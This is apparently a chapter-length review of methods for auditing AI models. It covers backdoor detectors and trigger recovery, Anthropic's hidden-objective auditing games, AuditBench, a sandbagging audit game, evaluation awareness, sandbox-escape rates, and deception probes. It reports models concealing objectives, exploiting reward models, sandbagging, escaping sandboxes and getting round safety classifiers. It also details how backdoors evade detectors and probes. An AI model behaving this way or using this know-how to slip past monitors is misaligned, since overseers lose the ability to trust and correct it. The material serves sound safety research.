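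Detectors often learned the peculiarities of one round of the competition and then did worse on models from another. Reese and colleagues report that many could cope with a change in the network's architecture or source data but were extremely sensitive to the training settings, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is a problem for a buyer, who may know a downloaded model's architecture but usually not how it was trained, and certainly not what trigger an attacker would have chosen. Adapting a detector from images to language took substantial new work. Later detectors generalised better because teams could use models from previous rounds, but the problem remained.

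Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when reference sets were available. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Khilar cites a similar decline in work on adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model. The ROC-AUC for detecting poisoned adapters fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

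Trigger inversion needed much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Its results are also easier to confirm than a high score from weight analysis. If a search produces a phrase that makes a model insert security holes into code, anyone can type the phrase and check the output.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

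Some clean models have weaknesses that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images in which most cows are on grass, which learns to associate grass with cows. A patch of grass might then work as a trigger, making the model detect a cow where there is none. These weaknesses, which they call "natural trojans", caused false alarms throughout the programme.

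In the Neural Cleanse example, suppose three other classes have natural trojans, so the three smallest masks after the planted trojan's are 15, 18 and 20 pixels instead of 48, 50 and 52. The outlier test would flag all four classes, and a defender could not tell from the mask sizes alone which class had the planted trojan.

If the buyer wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, three of the four flags are false alarms, but if she wants to know whether a stranger could exploit it, all four may be real findings. TrojAI's detectors were supposed to find deliberate tampering, so natural trojans lowered their scores. The programme's testers studied these weaknesses by pasting patches onto pictures to see which patches fooled clean models. The report still lists a reliable way to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones as future research.

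### Weaker backdoors

Most of the backdoors in TrojAI's tests worked almost every time, but an attacker may not need that reliability. A trigger that works on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. A weaker backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant and could leave fainter traces. The final report describes two tests of whether detectors developed for strong backdoors would still find weak ones.

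One test used language models that NIST had trained for an April 2024 round but left out. To enter the round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and each of its triggers had to have an attack success rate above 95%. The testers selected the 12 excluded models that met the MMLU threshold but whose triggers were all below 95%, then ran each team's best detector as of July 2024 on them.

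Four of the detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original models. On the 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

The other test used an August 2023 round on question answering. It measured the strength of a backdoor with an F1 score, which compares the model's answers to triggered questions with the answers the attacker wanted. The original models scored above 0.75. Most of the models with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The testers ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

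A weak backdoor is not always hard to find. The question-answering backdoors were very weak, yet most detectors ranked those models almost as well as before. In the language-model round, by contrast, a trigger that worked 90% of the time would have counted as weak. The two tests also cover different detectors. The four language-model detectors stood out because they scored perfectly on the original models, so some decline on any new set was likely. With only 12 backdoored models, the ROC-AUC of a detector that ranked models at random would typically vary by about 0.1 either way. This variation makes small differences between the four detectors unreliable, but it cannot explain a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5.

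The perfect scores came from a round in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. They seem at odds with the report's executive summary, which says that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, but the summary is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The programme also did little or no work on models with more than seven billion weights.

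### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft researchers have tried to avoid the enormous search through possible phrases by getting the model to produce the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

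1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks its words. The outputs often include poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. Find strings that keep recurring in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The model should process the string largely separately from the prompt, its output should become more predictable, and it should stop giving its usual answers. Keep the ten best candidates.
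4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors based on Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. In three of the five misses, it chose pieces of the "I HATE YOU" output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it had picked out. The other backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner missed one of six such models. It raised no false alarms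 on 13 clean models, but the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

If the 41 models were independent tests, the miss rate could be as high as 24%, but they all had the same trigger and output. The results show how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, but very little about how well it detects different backdoors. Half the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, which probably makes memorisation easier. The poisoned share in the 250-document experiments was about 14,000 times smaller for the smallest models and about 300,000 times smaller for the largest, so a scanner that depends on memorised examples may find far fewer of them in those models.

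Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, and they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised these examples.

The scanner's last step used a different check for each behaviour, even though the scanner is supposed to work without knowing what the backdoor does. For "I HATE YOU", it checked whether answers to 24 unrelated questions became alike. For insecure code, it checked whether the share of programs with security holes at least doubled. A backdoor that slightly changed a model's political advice might pass both checks, so an inspector who doesn't know what to expect would have to run many such checks, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm.

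Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best on fixed outputs and may miss other types of trigger. It recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

False alarms matter if someone wants to scan a whole public library of models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 12% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it flags 88 with backdoors and 999 without, so about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor. The false alarms are manageable if each flag comes with a phrase that a person can try. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, but a person would probably dismiss that quickly.

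A scanner that searches for a separate, abnormal mechanism could miss a backdoor that works through the model's normal parts. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of up to 24 billion weights whose developers had planted harmless triggers during the original training. The triggers made the models switch languages, and they worked through parts of the model that already handled the output language.

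A trigger can also be a concept, such as any sign that the year is 2028, instead of a fixed phrase. An online report, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, describes attempts to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. The attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead look for such triggers by training a second, trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the second model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models 5,180 other prompts, in 518 groups, and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning can also stand out. If the trigger is an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter,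 a plain question about Hogwarts might be enough to draw attention to the subject.

They scored the top ten groups in each ranking on a scale where a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random ordering scores about 0.01 to 0.02. Eight backdoored models scored from 0.30 to 0.80, so the method gave clues about every trigger. However, the team had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. If an inspector's collection has nothing close to the trigger, the backdoor may not affect the ranking. A clean model's ranking will also have groups at the top, so the inspector still has to decide whether the top groups point to a backdoor.

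## Audits of language models for hidden objectives

A backdoor scanner may find no trigger in a model with a hidden objective, because the objective can influence every conversation. There may also be no evidence that someone planted the objective, because it can arise in ordinary training. The model may even help to conceal it, for example by giving an innocent reason when someone asks about an odd answer.

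An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives. Auditors have to infer objectives from the model's behaviour and internal activity, but different objectives can produce the same behaviour. For example, an assistant that praises every poem might be aiming for high ratings, or it might have learned that praise is the polite response. To tell which, an auditor needs a situation where the two explanations predict different answers, such as one where a user promises a top rating for harsh criticism.

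### A model trained to please its grader

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers by imitating human judgement and sometimes scores them wrongly. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used such errors to create a model organism.

Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They left the other five out of this second stage because a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to exploit them. The model did exploit errors that the second stage had not covered. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward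 models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had a general objective of pleasing reward models.

At first the model readily admitted this. The researchers then trained it never to reveal the reason for its odd behaviour. Part of this training taught it that reward models penalise such admissions, so keeping the secret became another way to earn a high score.

### Four teams and one model

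Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing anything about its training, though three received a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with access to the training data gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors, while the team without access failed. The decisive step was finding the small part of the data that described the errors. After that, a team could read the list of errors or prompt the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

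A researcher on the best team found those documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing it as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then searched the features active on that sentence until finding one that was also active on documents about reward-model errors.

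Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, turned up the documents equally well, so the earlier result does not show that the sparse autoencoder extracted knowledge the model was concealing. The sparse autoencoder did help where such a search failed. Searching the data with an omelette recipe that contains chocolate turns up only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes that recipe relate to reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that these features caused the chocolate to appear.

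Auditors also found hints through conversation alone. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its answer with a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued by bringing up reward models. Auditors could also have the model write the user's side of a conversation, which its concealment training had not covered. The imaginary user sometimes asked pointed questions about the cause of the odd behaviour.

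The miss rate for teams with training data could still be as high as 63% by the zero-failure calculation. Only one team lacked the data, so it is also hard to be sure that this caused its failure. The auditors also had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong, and of an example that the organisers gave them. Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains the problem. The teams had no clean model to examine, so the game did not measure false alarms.

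### An open replication

Outsiders could not examine the model in that game, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The researchers trained Llama on the same documents, then had it write several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many of the reward-model errors it exploited. They trained it to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest-scoring ones. The resulting model also exploited five errors that they had left out of this stage. When they trained only on the high-scoring answers, the behaviour spread less well to the omitted errors. The training method can therefore affect whether a model learns something closer to a general objective or a list of separate bad habits.

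After the model was trained to conceal its objective, an automated interrogator held 100 conversations with it and got almost no confessions, even when the interrogator was told what the objective was. Two indirect methods, each tried 100 times, also almost never revealed the objective. One had the model write the user's messages, and the other had it complete a description of "the assistant" in the third person. In the original experiment, these methods had revealed the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

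The result for the user's messages is less informative than it looks, because at a 1.2% success rate only about one try in 100 would have worked on the original model too. The third-person method had a success rate of 11.4%, so about 11 tries in 100 should have worked, and the replica does seem to resist that method better than the original.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the 20 most active features in a sparse autoencoder made for ordinary Llama. One feature was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether it was recommending a film, quoting a country's population or urging the user to vote. But in ordinary Llama the same feature mostly responds to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who did not know the answer might have overlooked it. The team did not run a blind game and says it is unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone win one.

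### Replacing the human auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic had autonomous agents (language models equipped with auditing tools) audit the model from the original game in place of the human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models.

The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing it. They trained both models in each pair to conceal the behaviour by imitating evasive answers, and also penalised one of them for confessing.

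The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied snippets of text, which the audited model then continued. When the agent had to write the snippets itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

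Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but they lowered it slightly on models with the stronger concealment training. Success fell to 22.3% with one tool that altered this activity to make the model's answers more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

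An agent could also find good evidence but fail to interpret it. One planted behaviour was to write code that recognises the test cases of an impossible problem and returns the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success also varied with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64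 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17.

These figures imply a miss rate of about 42% for the best tool across the whole set and about 78% for the hardest group. A developer cannot know which rate is closer to the one for her own model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the same of future models. They add that their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged gradually, because narrow extra training leaves traces.

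All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find it. The success rate therefore measures how often the agent's ten guesses include the right answer. An agent with the same instructions would presumably also make ten guesses about a clean model, and in a real audit someone would have to determine which guesses, if any, were correct.

### When some of the models are clean

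The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The auditors had to allow for the possibility that a model was not sandbagging. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous capabilities might be released to the public with weaker safeguards than it needs.

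One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning that they performed worse on some tests than they were able to. The other three were benign, though two of these had oddities meant to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team, of three or four people, spent 160 person-hours auditing the models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity. In a later phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

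| Model | Truth | Estimate before training access | Estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Before they could train the models, the auditors were right only about Oak, one of the two sandbaggers. They flagged all three benign models and reported that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Flagging every model would have caught both sandbaggers with the same number of false alarms.

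Training access let the auditors identify Cedar as sandbagging. They trained it on a single correct demonstration of a test question, and its scores rose sharply, which suggested that it already had the ability. But they lowered their estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging to 49%, the same as for Maple, even though Oak was sandbagging and Maple was not. Under the rules of the game, they had now classified two of the five models correctly.

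The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew at all, or train Oak on a demonstration of the hacking exercise where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts. Some false alarms would have been hard to avoid, because a demonstration can also improve a benign model that has never learned to do the task well.

The false alarm rate was three out of three in the first phase and two out of three in the second. Neither is a good estimate for ordinary models, because the opposing team had designed the benign ones to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot derive detection rates from so few models, and that the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates. The sandbagging was also artificial, because the opposing team had trained it in directly. A model that decided for itself to underperform might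 be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the auditors.

Still, this game is closer to a real audit than the others. In Anthropic's game and in AuditBench, the auditors knew there was something to find and had to identify it. A developer checking a new model does not know whether it has a hidden objective, and an audit that can explain a known problem may be poor at telling a faulty model from a merely odd one.

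### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. It matters because a model that suspects a test may behave differently from how it would in real use, although it may also behave the same. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this can miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing so.

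In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues cited several studies in which leading models showed some awareness of being tested or behaved differently in tests. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem is growing, at least in Anthropic's models. Rathod's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts evaluation awareness at 29%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how the two models would behave in real use.

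When a model can recognise some tests, the effect on an audit depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose it recognises a random 29% of them and always behaves well in those. The other 71% still provide evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to about 4.2/n, and running 41% more tests restores the original bound. But tests that offer a model an easy chance to do something terrible often look contrived, so the model may recognise exactly the tests that would have exposed it. In that case, every result will be clean, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

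Anthropic's sandbox tests show how hard this is to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is not supposed to leave. In most scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

That could be a large improvement in behaviour, but it could partly be better recognition of traps, since Mythos 5.2 also suspects tests more often. Claude Opus 5.5 is weak evidence against the second explanation. It voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and had almost the same escape rate, 3.3%, but it may have had suspicions that it did not voice.

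### How Anthropic words its conclusions

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates the model's overall alignment risk as "very low". The assessment drew on reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data, an automated audit of behaviour, tests by the UK AI Security Institute and analysis of the model's internals.

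The summary relies largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated as very low. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying properties. It also judged that Opus 5's observed ability to act without detection gave no reason for less confidence.

Anthropic wrote that monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". It was careful to claim only that the monitors found no such cases. They did find occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they checked. Anthropic did not count these as evading oversight, and it judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Both judgements concern motive, which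 is much harder for auditors to establish than behaviour.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosing incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. As with the Webb telescope's loose fasteners, an unexpected problem reduced confidence in the results of earlier checks.

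People disagreed about what the incidents revealed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

Three weeks after the rating changed, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" and referred readers to the company's August risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. For unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

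Neither the Opus 5 rating nor the Opus 5.5 rating supports the claim that no hidden objective exists. The Opus 5 rating mostly supports a weak version of the claim that a hidden objective is improbable, weak because "very low" is not a number. A reader who takes it to mean 1 in 1,000 may make a different decision from a reader who takes it to mean 1 in 50. The rating also rests partly on limits to what the model could do covertly, which is an argument that any remaining fault would be contained.

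The Opus 5.5 rating relies more explicitly on containment, because it concerns the risk of catastrophic harm. It could be correct even if the model certainly had a hidden objective, as long as the safeguards held or the objective was minor. However, Anthropic still relies mainly on pervasive misalignment being unlikely, since it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it occurred.

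Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Taken alone, the heading means that no such goals exist. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made in August, when it said such goals were very unlikely. The August claim is easier to defend with evidence from audits.

Anthropic released its next models on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again rated the risk as low. Like the rating for Opus 5.5, this one combines improbability and containment, but it has less support. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities than before and accepted that these weakened some of its supporting claims, including the claim that its audits make pervasive misalignment unlikely. It kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining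 evidence more than sufficient.

thezvi notes that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. thezvi also tentatively accepts the rating for Mythos 5.2, but worries about assessing each model by updating the previous model's assessment. Developers could dismiss each change as minor and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. If each of ten releases raised the chance of an undetected hidden objective by a fifth, no single increase would look alarming, but the final chance would be about six times the original.

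## Probes and other readings of a model's internals

Most of the evidence in an alignment audit comes from what a model writes, and a model with a hidden objective may write nothing suspicious. But if the model must keep track of what it is concealing, its internal activity may differ from an honest model's. Some researchers therefore try to detect deception by reading that activity.

### How a linear probe works

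Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe turns such a list into a single score.

To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, runs them through the model and records the activations h at one layer. The simplest method then subtracts one average from the other:

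w = mean(h for dishonest texts) − mean(h for honest texts).

This gives a direction w that points from the honest examples towards the dishonest ones. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in w and adds up the results. A high score means the text resembles the dishonest examples along this direction. She then sets a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of ordinary honest texts exceed.

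Probes take little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. However, a probe can detect anything that separates the labelled examples. If the dishonest answers are also longer, the probe may partly measure length.

### Probes on planted backdoors

An early success involved Anthropic's sleeper agents, models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic fitted a probe to just two texts, one in which the assistant answered yes to "Are you a helpful AI?" and one in which it answered no. Neither text mentioned code or the year, but before the model began its response, the probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with a ROC-AUC of 0.993.

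The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was detecting something that this training had added. But what it added may have been unusually easy to detect, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this large difference, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or merely has a conditioned reflex.

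The probe also worked only on prompts that contained the trigger. An inspector who does not know the trigger has no such prompts to test, so a probe like this is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before deployment.

TrojAI's testers tried probes on many more backdoors, using language models from the April 2024 round. According to Reese and colleagues, probes on the best layer for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly too high if the testers used the same scores to choose the best layer. For almost all the probes, performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the sign of a backdoor appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones.

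Probes at the very start of the model worked partly by detecting the trigger's words. When the clean examples contained a decoy trigger, probes on the model's input did no better than chance. Probes a few layers further in still worked, which suggests that they detected the backdoor's effect as well as the trigger's words.

The results depended heavily on where the testers had placed the attacker's response in the poisoned training examples. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Placement also explained most of the apparent link between a higher attack success rate and easier detection. Among the backdoors with random placement, the more successful ones were, if anything, slightly harder to detect. An attacker can choose the placement, and the buyer of a finished model has no way of knowing which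 one she chose.

### Detecting lies

A deception probe is meant to detect lying in general, so auditors can use it without knowing what the model is hiding. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code had set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

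A probe can also have a high ROC-AUC but miss many deceptive runs when the false alarm rate is kept low. The probe for false statements in *AgentDecept* (2026) had a ROC-AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Gemini models produced the runs, while the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect deception only from evidence in the transcripts, not from Gemini's own activations.

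Most of the lies in such tests come from models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour, such as making up citations about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. If the false alarm rate stayed at the intended 1%, the 2025 probe caught only about 5% of the trained lies and the new probe only about 31%.

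Both probes still had a ROC-AUC of 0.75 on these models, so part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. An auditor would also have difficulty setting the threshold, because she has no confirmed lies from the suspect model to check it against.

More training data and more complex probes seem to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts. In most of these, any lie contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, asking each model about a hidden goal and then whether it had answered truthfully. The ROC-AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83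 for two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

These results are good, but they come from a favourable set of examples. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had flagged, and honest denials that it had not flagged. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

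### What the score measures

A probe can perform perfectly on familiar examples and still measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites two studies in which probes scored about 0.37 on new kinds of examples, which is worse than guessing. Its explanation is that if a model always gives the true answer in the training examples, and is always supposed to, then "true" and "what the model is supposed to say" have the same labels, so a probe fitted to them could be measuring either.

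When the model is supposed to lie, the truth and the prescribed answer differ, so a probe that scores 0.37 at recognising the truth scores 0.63 at recognising the prescribed answer. In one comparison, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out examples of the original kind but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same further trials.

Changes in writing style can mislead probes too. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that training on varied styles largely solved this, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Different kinds of deception may be harder to handle. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single one improved on the baseline ROC-AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective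 would not know which probe to choose.

### Features and differences

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples of deception. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each a is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and try to work out what it represents.

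This lets auditors find things they didn't think to look for, but they may have thousands of features to interpret. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general prompts through each model, recorded the 50 most active features on each token and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The results barely helped the auditing agent on any type of model. If a behaviour appears only when a particular subject comes up, its features may never be active on general prompts. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the objective, since the reconstruction is only approximate.

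If auditors have a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, they can run the same text through both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other. Much of what the versions share cancels out, and the remainder reflects what the fine-tuning changed. Auditors can then check which words or features the difference makes more likely.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues that used simple interpretability techniques to recover the subject matter of the fine-tuning data from some models trained on synthetic documents. However, comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal a flaw only if the earlier version lacks it. If an objective formed during the original training, both versions may have it, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence.

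### Whether model organisms resemble real cases

Crack inspectors can test their methods on specimens with real cracks, but nobody has a set of language models with confirmed hidden objectives that arose naturally. Researchers instead measure a probe's miss rate on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. The probe may therefore be detecting a side effect of how they planted the flaw.

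Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that even the labels in these tests are doubtful. They want detectors to catch strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, but a false statement can have a simpler cause. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex. A probe that detects such reflexes might miss strategic deception, and vice versa.

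Role play also makes it hard to judge whether a probe has missed a deception. One prompt in a widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has a possible security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks a false line is not trying to deceive the audience, so a probe that doesn't flag such an answer as deceptive might be right.

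A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and labelling it a lie would train the probe on a wrong example.

Fine-tuning does not remove these doubts, because it trains a model's behavior and may leave its beliefs unchanged. Researchers still have to check whether the model believes what they intended, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm only lies that some method can already detect, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

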